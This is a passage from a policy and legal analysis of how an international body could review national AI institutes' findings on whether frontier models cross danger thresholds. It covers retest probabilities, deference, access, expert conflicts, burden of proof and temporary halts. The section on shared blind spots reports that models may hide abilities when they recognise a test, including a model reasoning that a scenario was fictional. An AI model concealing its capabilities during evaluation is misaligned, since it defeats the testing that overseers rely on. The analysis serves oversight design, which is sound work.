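P × (1 − D) ÷ [P × (1 − D) + (1 − P) × C] = 0.06 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 7.3%

After a positive finding, the chance that it really crossed is:

P × D ÷ [P × D + (1 − P) × (1 − C)] = 0.14 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 77.8%

Whether 7.3% is low enough depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that missing a crossing is 20 times as harmful as halting a model needlessly, and let *p* be the chance of a crossing. If a needless halt does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 20*p* from letting the model continue and 1 − *p* from halting it. Halting does less expected harm when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). The negative finding leaves a 7.3% chance of a crossing, so the finding is not enough to justify letting the model continue.

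Now suppose a second team, independent of the first, retests the model. It detects 60% of crossings and clears 90% of the models that have not crossed. If its result is also negative, we can use the same formula with 7.3% as the starting chance:

0.073 × 0.40 ÷ [0.073 × 0.40 + 0.927 × 0.90] ≈ 3.4%

That is below 4.8%, so the model can continue. The second team is worse than the institute on both measures, but its result still changes the decision because it might have caught what the institute missed.

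The table follows 1,000 such models through both tests, and adds a weaker institute that detects only half of crossings.

| | Institute detects 70% | Institute detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 crossed, 800 did not (20%) | 200 crossed, 800 did not (20%) |
| Cleared by the institute | 60 crossed, 760 did not (7.3%) | 100 crossed, 760 did not (11.6%) |
| Cleared by both teams | 24 crossed, 684 did not (3.4%) | 40 crossed, 684 did not (5.5%) |

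With the weaker institute, the chance stays above 4.8% even after two negative findings. A single negative finding would be enough only if the institute detected at least 81% of crossings.

We can also compare the costs of three policies for the 820 models that the stronger institute clears, counting each needless halt as 1 and each missed crossing as 20:

- Accepting every negative finding costs 1,200, because 60 crossings go ahead.
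- Halting all 820 models costs 760.
- Retesting them all and halting those that fail costs 556, from 24 missed crossings and 76 needless halts.

Retesting is the cheapest policy as long as each retest costs less than about a quarter of what a needless halt would. This is a better argument for retesting than general distrust of national institutes, because it applies even if the institute is completely honest.

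Positive findings are much harder to overturn by retesting. If the institute finds a crossing and an independent retest does not, the chance of a crossing falls only from 77.8% to about 61%. It would take six independent negative retests to bring it below 4.8%. A reviewer who doubts a positive finding would do better to check the logs to see whether the success was genuine.

These numbers apply to a model that experts already suspect. At a 20% starting chance, halting would be the better choice even without a test, so the institute's finding matters mainly because it might clear the model. If the starting chance were below about 14%, one negative finding from the stronger institute would be enough to clear it. Disagreement about the starting chance can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the tests.

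### When both tests miss the same thing

The 3.4% figure holds only if the two teams make mistakes independently. If a model hides its ability whenever it recognises a test, both teams may miss that ability for the same reason. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

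Different testers' methods can also have the same weaknesses. UK AISI says its setup probably slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it did not try elicitation methods specific to them. CAISI did not test any version of the model with its trained refusals removed, although anyone with the weights can remove them. CAISI also runs some of its tests with Inspect, software that UK AISI publishes. Sharing software makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in it could affect both institutes' results.

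To see how much this matters, keep the stronger institute's figures and vary how many of its 60 missed crossings the retest catches:

| Share of the institute's misses that the retest catches | Crossings still missed | Chance of a crossing after two negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (independent mistakes) | 24 | 3.4% |
| 43% | 34 | 4.8% |
| 30% | 42 | 5.8% |
| 0% (a completely shared blind spot) | 60 | 8.1% |

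The second team might detect 60% of all crossings in every row, but the decision depends on how many it detects of the crossings that the institute missed. If it detects fewer than about 43% of those crossings, two negative findings are not enough to let the model continue.

If the second team completely shares the institute's blind spot, a second negative result slightly raises the chance that the model is dangerous, from 7.3% to 8.1%, because the retest wrongly flags some safe models but catches none of the dangerous ones the institute missed. A review body should therefore choose a second team with different tools, and preferably different ideas about how a model might fail. A less skilled team that works differently could be more useful than an excellent one that repeats the institute's methods.

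### When governments dispute the costs

The ratio of 20 to 1 is a policy choice, and tests cannot show whether it is right. The level at which halting becomes cheaper is 1 ÷ (1 + ratio), so the decision changes as follows:

| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a needless halt | Halt if the chance is above | Is one negative finding enough (7.3%)? | Are two enough (3.4%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 16.7% | Yes | Yes |
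| 10 times | 9.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 times | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| 50 times | 2.0% | No | No |

An independent retest can change the decision only if the ratio is between about 13 and 28. Below that range, the institute's negative finding is enough on its own, and above it, even two negative findings are not enough.

Governments will probably choose different ratios because they would bear different losses. Suppose the developer's home country would bear the full cost of a needless halt but only a quarter of the harm from a missed crossing. If it counted only its own losses, its ratio would be 5 instead of 20. It could then sincerely regard one negative finding as enough, while countries that shared the rest of the harm would want a halt. More testing would not resolve this disagreement. Governments need to agree on a ratio, or at least on a maximum acceptable chance of error, before they are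 considering a particular model and developer.

### How much to defer on each question

The recommendations below are inferences from trade and human rights law and from the calculation above. No court or treaty has applied them to AI. They use the six questions that make up a finding and assume the institute has tested a model from its own country.

| Question | Deference to a positive finding | Deference to a negative finding |
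|---|---|---|
| What do the threshold's words mean? | None | None |
| Do the tests measure that ability? | Moderate | Low |
| Was elicitation strong enough? | High | Low |
| What are the scores, and how large is their error? | None on anything the reviewer can recount; moderate on the choice of statistical method | The same |
| Do the scores justify the conclusion? | Moderate; a credible minority view is enough | Low; the institute must answer credible evidence of danger |
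| How much risk is acceptable? | High if the state has chosen to be stricter than the agreement | None if the agreement sets the level; moderate if it leaves the choice to the institute |

The recommendation on meaning has the most support. Guzman argues that if each state could interpret trade rules for itself, the same obligation would mean different things in different countries. Anthropic's experience shows how tempting a convenient reading can be. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged Claude Opus 4.7 already met its old weapons threshold "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. The company may have been right about the risk, but under a treaty the states or the review body should make that judgement.

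Guzman would also have panels check verifiable facts themselves and be strict about whether a government considered all the relevant evidence. A government can make a bad decision look reasonable by leaving out evidence, and an outsider can often spot the omission. An AI institute would therefore have to account for every test run. The choice of statistical method deserves more deference, because competent analysts can disagree about it. In a dispute over cotton yarn, a WTO panel accepted the American method of gathering data as "not unjustifiable", although it recognised other methods.

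The table sets lower deference on scientific judgement than Guzman, who would defer almost completely. His reasons are somewhat persuasive for positive findings but less so for negative ones, because the harm from a mistaken negative falls largely on other countries. The low deference on elicitation follows most directly from the calculation, in which an honest institute that detects 70% of crossings still leaves too much risk at a ratio of 20 to 1.

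A reviewer should defer less than the table suggests to a positive finding about a foreign model, especially on whether the tests measure the right ability, because the institute's government may want to hold back a rival. A negative finding about a foreign model deserves little extra trust, since the American evaluations show that negative findings can also serve national interests.

An institute should also be able to earn more deference. Cai suggests that the WTO could defer more to a government that has already looked for the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. A review body could likewise defer more to an AI institute that arranged an independent retest, with different tools, before it cleared a model. The body could then concentrate on whether the two teams were likely to have missed the same thing.

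## Running the review: access, experts, burden of proof and interim measures

To apply any standard of review, a review body needs evidence, competent advice and a rule for cases that the evidence does not settle. It usually also needs access to the model. No treaty sets out a procedure for reviewing capability findings. Trade law supplies parts of one, and events in late 2026 show where such a procedure could fail.

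### What the institute hands over

The review starts with a file from the institute:

| Document | What the reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Test plan, with its date | Whether the institute ran the tests it had planned |
| Elicitation record | Which tools and techniques the testers tried, and which they left out |
| Logs of every run started | Whether the successes add up and whether any runs are missing |
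| Error estimates | How high a success rate the results still allow |
| Written argument | How the institute read the threshold, and whether its conclusion follows |
| Dissent | What objections staff raised and how the institute answered them |
| Contacts with the developer and ministers | Who saw drafts and what changes they asked for |

An institute that followed the international network's July guidance would already have much of this. The main additions are the last two rows. Staff who ran the tests know which shortcuts mattered, so their objections may be the quickest way for a reviewer to find a weak point. They should be able to send objections directly to the review body, with their names removed from the copy that governments see. An empty dissent section is only weak evidence that staff agreed with the finding, because they may have been afraid to object.

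The file also has to identify exactly what the institute tested, because a chat product with filters may refuse a task that its underlying model would complete without them. According to AISI, Singapore's institute has published separate advice on testing whole AI systems rather than models.

A reviewer may suspect that the institute wrote its test plan after seeing the results. To rule this out, the institute could send the review body a cryptographic hash of the plan before testing begins. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but changing even one word of the plan would produce a different string. In a dispute, the reviewer would compute the hash of the plan in the file and check that it matches the one sent before testing.

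### What the institute may withhold

The Canadian institute would withhold dangerous test material and what evaluators learn about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. AISI explains that it wants to prevent misuse and keep test material out of training data.

Those are strong reasons not to publish the material, but weaker reasons to keep it from a few reviewers with security clearance. The institute could let these reviewers read it on its premises without taking copies. It would give the challenging government a list of the withheld items, with the reason for withholding each, and a summary of their contents. Scores, the number of runs and the list of tools would rarely need this protection.

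The testing procedure itself can also be secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House completed a framework, voluntary for developers, for measuring how well American models can hack. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published it. A foreign reviewer who could not read the framework could not tell whether American testers had followed it, so even process-based review would fail at the first step.

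### How Britain lost and regained early access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

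Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, collected the parties' responses:

- The American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".
- Anthropic declined to comment. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, and its launch announcement said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners.
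- OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.
- The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the report. The institute could still test a model once it was on sale, but a warning would then come too late to prevent the release.

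The White House soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times based on Telegraph reporting, said that American developers could again give Britain early access without defying the administration. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute regained access after 17 days. It adds that the institute can no longer take this access for granted, because it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and would need legislation to gain that power.

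Washington controlled access more than once in 2026. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a dispute over a negative finding, the government that controls access would often be the one defending the finding. An agreement that relied on voluntary access would therefore let that government decide whether the challenger could test the finding.

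### What a reviewer can do without the model

Access can be partial, and each level allows a different kind of review:

| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The file only | Recount scores, check the reasoning, compare the plan with the logs | Finding out what better elicitation would have achieved |
| The file and the public version | Repeat some tests | Abilities hidden by safeguards, or present only in another version |
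| The exact version the institute tested, with safeguards off | Run new tests with new tools | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| The model's weights, with enough computing power | Run new tests and train the model further | Whatever nobody thinks of trying |

A reviewer with only the file is limited to process-based or reasonableness review. Suppose the institute tested a model without web search, saw no successes and cleared it. The reviewer can find that omitting web search was unreasonable or broke the agreed protocol. But the file doesn't show what the model would have done with web search, so the reviewer can't conduct a de novo review.

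The one exception is when the logs contain a genuine success that the institute missed or wrongly discounted. The reviewer can then find from the file alone that the model crossed the threshold.

An agreement that promises de novo review has to guarantee access to the model. The guarantee should cover the exact version that the institute tested, since the company may have updated or withdrawn it by the time a dispute begins. Developers worry about theft of their weights, so reviewers could run their tests on the developer's computers. They would then depend on the developer to supply the right version and record the runs faithfully, and would need some way to check both.

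### Confirming a discovery that nobody may see

Governments sometimes share evidence with an ally but not with the public, as happened in December 2026 with a discovery about encryption.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed it the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

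Outsiders learned from the British confirmation that a second government with its own cryptographers was willing to say publicly that the discovery was genuine. The confirmation also cleared up confusion about which attack the NSA meant in its warning, since Anthropic had published a different, theoretical one that Monday. Whitehouse said the two were unrelated.

But the confirmation leaves open most of what a reviewer of a capability finding would need to know:

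- **How independent it was.** The information came from the United States. From the word "valid" alone, an outsider cannot tell whether British experts worked through the mathematics themselves or relied on an American analysis.
- **How serious the weakness is.** The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive. Without the names of the algorithms, nobody outside can check that.
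- **How much the models did.** A mathematical weakness is equally real whether a model found it alone or experts guided it at every step. A capability threshold might depend on precisely that difference.

Some discoveries are much easier to confirm than others. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can check a complete attack that runs in a few hours by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

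A foreign expert could confirm a positive capability finding in a day if the institute has a recording of the model doing the dangerous task and the means to repeat it. No single demonstration can confirm a negative finding. An ally that has seen the evidence and agrees that the model is safe may have seen only the same weak tests.

A review body could make better use of secret evidence by sending several cleared reviewers, including at least one from a country not closely allied with the institute's government. They would publish answers to fixed questions, such as whether they ran any tests themselves and whether the institute refused them anything. The challenging government would also need enough detail to reply. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *A. and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), in which security-cleared lawyers represented terrorism suspects who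 could not see all the evidence against them. The Court held that this was fair only if the suspects knew enough about the allegations to give those lawyers effective instructions. In an AI dispute, it would not be enough for the institute to say that it used classified tests, but it might be enough to say that it tested planning and troubleshooting without laboratory software.

### Why two experts compromised the second hormone case

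Reviewers who are not AI specialists will need experts to explain the evidence, and a badly chosen expert can undo the whole review. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), its ruling in the second hormone case, is the best guide to this problem.

The panel had consulted Dr Jacques Boisseau and Dr Alan Boobis. Both had served on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a UN-backed body that had assessed the hormones and set safe daily intakes for some of them. Boisseau chaired its 1999 session, and Boobis was one of two people responsible for the report. In its risk assessment, the EC rejected JECFA's approach and called some of JECFA's data outdated. The panel nevertheless asked both men whether the EC's assessment was adequate.

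The panel thought the two experts' experience was an advantage because they knew JECFA's work intimately. It also argued that JECFA decided by consensus, so its reports were not their personal work, and that scientists are used to reviewing studies that contradict their own. The Appellate Body rejected these arguments. It noted that Boisseau had used JECFA's conclusions as the benchmark for judging the EC's, and thought anyone in that position would tend to defend the earlier assessment. It found an objective basis for "justifiable doubts" about both experts' independence and held that the panel had violated the EC's right to a fair process.

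The Appellate Body's decisive objection was that the panel had asked the two experts to judge a direct criticism of their own work. It did not object to their strong opinions, which it expected experts to have. It also dismissed a complaint about Boobis's funding from pharmaceutical companies, because the EC had not shown that those companies had links with producers of the hormones or other veterinary drugs.

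### Finding experts in a small field

Canada had warned that excluding JECFA's scientists would greatly shrink the pool of qualified people. The WTO Appellate Body acknowledged the difficulty but said the parties' right to a fair process took priority.

The pool is probably smaller in AI evaluation, where people move between developers, institutes and nonprofits. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up organisations like the British institute, often with British help, and several national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. An expert from a third country may therefore have ties to the institute under review without having worked there.

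If a review body excluded everyone with a connection, it might have nobody left. The hormone ruling suggests looking at how the connection bears on the particular question:

| The expert's connection | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|
| Helped to produce the disputed finding, or the developer's own evaluation of the model | Exclude as an adviser; the parties may call the expert as a witness |
| Designed the test that one side criticises | Let the expert explain how the test works, but ask someone else whether the criticism is right |
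| Owns shares in the developer or a direct competitor | Exclude |
| Once worked for the developer on something unrelated | Disclose, and exclude only if there is a specific reason for doubt |
| Uses the same software as the institute | Disclose, and get a second opinion if the dispute concerns the software |

The second row is the closest to the JECFA problem. Suppose an institute departs from the international network's guidance because it thinks the recommended method underestimates models' capabilities. The people who wrote the guidance would be the obvious experts to consult, but they would be judging criticism of their own work.

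Splitting the questions among specialists also helps. A statistician with no AI background can say whether ten trials support a conclusion, and a virologist can judge whether a set of tasks resembles real laboratory work. The body then needs AI evaluators mainly for elicitation, and it can choose them from people with different institutional ties.

Experts should disclose any facts that might suggest a conflict of interest and let the review body decide whether one exists. Boisseau instead wrote that as a civil servant he had no conflict. His statement did not mention JECFA, although his curriculum vitae did. The review body should also rule on objections to experts before they start work. The EC objected repeatedly during the panel's proceedings but got a ruling in its favour only on appeal. By that stage in an AI dispute, the developer might already have released the model.

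### Who has to prove what

Even with good access and good experts, a review may end without a clear answer. The burden of proof then decides the result. For a negative finding there are three main options:

| Who bears the burden | Result if the evidence is inconclusive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The challenging government must show that the model crossed | The finding stands | The challenger may have no access to the model |
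| The institute must show that the model did not cross | The finding falls | Challengers could force a full defence of every finding at little cost |
| The challenger must raise a credible doubt, and the institute must then answer it | The finding stands if the doubt is not credible, and falls if it is credible and unanswered | Someone must decide what counts as credible |

WTO law usually works much like the third row. The complaining state first has to present enough evidence to establish a case, and the other side then has to rebut it. The second hormone case was unusual because the EC had brought it but was also defending its own ban. The WTO Appellate Body said the EC had to describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the faults found in 1998. For the provisional part of the ban, the EC also had to identify the gaps in the science, and the panel could then limit its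 review to those gaps.

Shifting the burden also seems the best option for AI, because each side would have to prove what it is in a position to know. The challenger can read the file and identify a missing tool, and the institute, which has the model, can then rerun the test with that tool.

A doubt should count as credible if it comes from a qualified source, points to something specific and could change the result if correct. For example, another institute might show that adding web search greatly improves similar models on the same tasks. The bare claim that more testing might reveal more would not qualify.

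A government that blocks access should not benefit from the resulting lack of evidence. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), the Appellate Body held that a panel may draw adverse inferences when a state refuses to provide information the panel requested. An AI agreement could go further and shift the burden of proof automatically if the developer or its government refuses access without a good reason.

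The agreement must also set the standard of proof, which is how sure the reviewer must be. Courts in civil cases often ask whether a claim is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. In the earlier example, where a missed crossing was 20 times as harmful as a needless halt, halting was the better choice once the probability of a crossing exceeded about 4.8%. If the challenger had to prove a crossing on the civil standard, a developer could continue at about ten times that probability. The institute should instead have to show that the probability is below the maximum the states have agreed.

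For positive findings, the burden of proof can shift to the developer sooner. Once the institute has logged a success, it is reasonable to ask the developer to show that the success was not genuine, for instance because the model found the solution online.

States could also reward institutes that follow an agreed protocol. Under the SPS Agreement, a food safety measure that conforms to international standards is presumed lawful unless a complainant shows otherwise. But a state that chooses a stricter measure does not face a heavier burden of proof. The WTO Appellate Body repeated its 1998 view that such a burden could amount to a penalty. In an AI agreement, a similar presumption should cover only the questions that the protocol addresses. An institute that followed the network's July guidance could be presumed to have tuned its prompts properly, but not to have reached the right conclusion,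 because the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results.

### The four conditions for a provisional measure

A review takes time, and a developer could release the model before it ends. Trade law has a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, a state may restrict a product provisionally if it meets four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
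2. The state bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The state seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The state reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A state must meet the first two conditions to adopt the measure and the last two to keep it. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), Japan failed to meet the last two. It required exporters to test its pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit, but it had not gathered information that would show whether this was necessary. This information was relatively easy to collect, and the Appellate Body held that about four years was too long for Japan to go without reviewing the rule.

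Evidence is "insufficient" when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. The second hormone case raised the question of whether evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient. JECFA had assessed all five hormones under the EC's provisional ban, so it evidently thought the evidence was good enough. The panel said a state could reopen the matter only with a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the "fundamental precepts" of earlier knowledge.

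The WTO Appellate Body rejected this test as too strict. It held that small scientific advances do not make earlier evidence insufficient, and neither does the mere possibility of more research. But a state does not have to wait for a complete change in how scientists understand the subject. It may act provisionally when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment. JECFA's assessments counted as evidence that the science was sufficient, but were not conclusive.

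This reasoning suits negative capability findings well. Such a finding should not by itself rule out a temporary halt, and a challenger should not have to discredit AI evaluation as a whole to get one. If researchers publish a new technique that makes similar models much better at hacking, an older finding may no longer be reliable, even if nobody has tried the technique on the model in question.

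### A temporary halt with an expiry date

Adapted to AI, the four conditions might look like this:

| SPS condition | Condition for a temporary halt |
|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | The reviewer identifies a specific gap that prevents a reliable answer, such as the lack of any test with web search. |
| Available pertinent information | Some evidence points to danger, such as a partial success, another institute's result or a serious incident. |
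| Seeking more information | The review body orders a test that could fill the gap, and the developer provides the model. |
| Review within a reasonable time | The halt ends on a fixed date unless the body renews it for stated reasons. |

The third condition needs the most change. In trade law, the state that imposes the restriction has to look for more evidence. The EC could commission studies because scientists anywhere could obtain the hormones, but a government that wants to halt a foreign model cannot study it without the developer's help. If the agreement copied Article 5.7 exactly, the developer could refuse access and then argue that the halt was unlawful because the government had not gathered more evidence.

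Trade law's "reasonable period" is also too vague. The EC's provisional ban was already five years old when the Appellate Body ruled on it in 2008. A fixed expiry date would prevent such a long halt, but a developer could delay the tests until that date. If the halt instead lasted until the institute proved the model safe, a rival government could prolong the dispute. The countdown to expiry should therefore pause while the developer or its government withholds access, but continue during delays caused by the challenger or the review body.

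The order must also specify which activities it stops. A ban on release leaves the company free to use the disputed model internally, and the company could use it to help build its successor before the review ends. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute to a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the letter says that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, though how far this will go is highly uncertain. If the threshold concerns automating AI research, a ban on release alone would leave most of the danger in place.

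### Why a short pause needs less evidence

A temporary halt does less harm than an indefinite one, so it should require less proof. The invented figures for an independent retest illustrate how much less. The retest detects 60% of crossings and wrongly flags 10% of safe models. A missed crossing does 20 units of harm, and a needless indefinite halt does 1. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed and *c* the harm from pausing a safe model during the retest.

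The retest prevents 60% of the harm from a missed crossing, which is worth 12*p*. Every safe model bears the cost of the pause, and one in ten then also faces a needless halt, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × (*c* + 0.1). Pausing is better than letting the model continue when:

12*p* > (1 − *p*) × (*c* + 0.1)

| Cost of the pause, compared with a needless indefinite halt | Pause if the chance of a crossing is above |
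|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.8% |

If a pause causes little loss, the body can act at a quarter of the level of risk that would justify an indefinite halt. That advantage disappears if the pause causes half as much loss as an indefinite halt, because the minimum risk needed to justify it then rises back to about 4.8%. A slow review prolongs the pause and so weakens the case for pausing at all.

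The calculation assumes that the full harm would follow if the model stayed available during the retest. This assumption is realistic for an open-weight release, which nobody can reverse, but it overstates the danger of a model on the company's own servers, which the company can withdraw if the retest finds a problem. A review body could allow limited use of such a model during the review, for example by hospitals or cyber defenders, while forbidding the release of its weights.

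### Deadlines and the cost of delay

Delay harms different people depending on whether the model is halted. During a halt, the developer loses sales and may fall behind its rivals, and users lose any benefit from the model. Without a halt, people in every country bear the risk that the institute missed something. Each side therefore has a reason to slow the review when the interim position suits it.

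The interval between models, recently eight or nine weeks for one leading developer, is a better guide to how long a review should take than WTO disputes, which last years. As an illustration, a review of about eight weeks might allow one week for the institute to deliver the file, one to arrange access and settle objections to experts, four for the retest and two for the decision. Question-and-answer tests could be much quicker, while a human uplift study on biological weapons might need longer and justify a renewal.

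Such a schedule leaves little room for political interruptions. The 17 days for which the British institute lost early access in 2026 would have used up more than half the time for the retest. For the same reason, access should be arranged before a dispute begins. Developers could store a sealed copy of each tested version, with the software needed to run it, and agree on where reviewers would use it.

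The review body will sometimes need to act before a full review is complete. The encryption case shows that governments can act quickly on evidence they keep secret. The NCSC advised organisations to move urgently to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, although the public did not know which algorithms were weak. That advice is easier to justify than a halt, because the move was already planned and organisations will benefit from it even if the threat proves smaller than expected. A halt on secret evidence harms a developer that cannot see the case against it, so it should last days rather than weeks, until security-cleared reviewers have examined the evidence and the developer has received a summary it can answer.

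## Writing the review clause and applying it to a disputed finding

Drafters who want to settle these matters in a treaty have little to copy. The most detailed proposals for an AI agreement give someone the power to order a halt but don't specify how closely anyone should check the finding it is based on.

### Who decides in existing proposals

National institutes have the largest role in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to let the institutes test it during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", the member states should ensure that its development pauses. The proposal doesn't define "unacceptable" or explain whether one institute's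 conclusion is enough. It also has no appeal process and no rule for when institutes disagree.

Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise each other's results, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Taken literally, this means the other institutes would defer completely because they lack access, which doesn't make the first institute's result any more likely to be right. Complete deference also fits poorly with the British institute's statement, which Scholefield and colleagues quote, that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. If so, other countries have little reason to accept a result without looking at how the institute reached it.

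The same paper summarises a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify states instead of individual models. The organisation would check whether a state complies with international standards, which resembles process-based review of a whole national system. A certified state's institute could still be wrong about a particular model.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the decision to an international body in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to base their limits on capability, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Their draft treaty therefore sets limits by computing power, banning the largest training runs and putting medium-sized ones under a Coalition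 Technical Body. If monitoring during a run indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause the run until it considers continuing safe. It can also test models itself, so it would have no national finding to defer to.

A political body, the Executive Council, oversees the technical body. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions without giving reasons. Any party can also raise a concern about another's compliance. The other party then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to respond, after which the council can take up the dispute. The article on disputes contains no standard of review. Because the council needs consensus for any proactive decision, the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself.

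Company leaders have been less specific. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes OpenAI's June 2026 call for an organisation that would enable "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". The quoted wording leaves open who would decide this. A separate OpenAI document, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (3 June 2026), proposed making CAISI the main US federal institution for frontier AI safety. A strong national institute and an international organisation that can call for a slowdown could easily disagree about the same model.

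SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was proposing a body that sets standards, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred rules closer to those of the US aviation regulator. It called enforcement "the open question". A body that only set standards could tell institutes how to test but could not overturn a finding.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants companies to slow down and has called for coordination with China. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) links the essay to the coming change of control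 in the US Congress. A national law based on these principles would shape the initial national finding and the evidence for it. Embedded evaluators, for example, could give a foreign reviewer a second account of how a test went.

### How closely the body reviews each question

A clause that fills these gaps has to set the standard of review, who can start a review, who bears the burden of proof, what applies during the review, the remedy and the voting rule. The sample wordings below are illustrative and don't come from any treaty.

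For the standard of review, a drafter could choose between a general phrase and a rule for each question:

- **Illustration A:** "The review body shall make an objective assessment of the finding."
- **Illustration B:** "The review body shall decide for itself what the threshold means and whether the institute reported its results correctly. It shall accept the institute's other technical choices if the institute gives coherent reasons for them and answers any credible evidence of danger. Before it upholds a negative finding, it shall decide for itself whether elicitation was strong enough."

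Illustration A uses the WTO's words and leaves the same gap, but states may agree on it more easily because each can interpret it the way it prefers. Illustration B is longer and would take more negotiation. It gives institutes a fair idea of what they must prove, and its last sentence requires the closest check where an honest mistake is most likely.

### Who can start a review

- **Illustration A:** "Any party may request a review within 30 days of receiving a finding."
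- **Illustration B:** "The review body shall also review one in five negative findings, which it shall choose at random."

A body could use both rules, because random checks would cover findings that no government wanted to challenge. Developers also need a right to request review, at least of positive findings.

Staff at the institute may be the first to know about a problem. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would protect people who report violations, including false declarations, and offer them asylum. A review clause could let the body open a case based on such a report without naming its source.

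If reviews are easy to request, a rival could request them just to delay a competitor's releases. The draft treaty addresses a similar problem by limiting inspectors to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. A similar cap on reviews might work, but the state that hosts most frontier developers could use up its quota quickly. Letting the body reject vague requests within a few days would probably be better.

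### The burden of proof and the position during the review

Researchers disagree about who should have to prove what. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries, though they accept that a full explanation of how a model reaches its conclusions is not yet possible. The two approaches lead to different clauses:

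- **Illustration A:** "The finding stands unless the requesting party shows that the model crossed the threshold."
- **Illustration B:** "If the requesting party raises a specific and credible doubt, the finding stands only if the institute shows, with 95% confidence, that the model is below the threshold."

Righetti's argument has some force for easy tests such as biology quizzes, where a high score proves little. But that is a reason to write harder tests. It doesn't show that a low score after weak elicitation is safe to rely on. Illustration B suits negative findings better.

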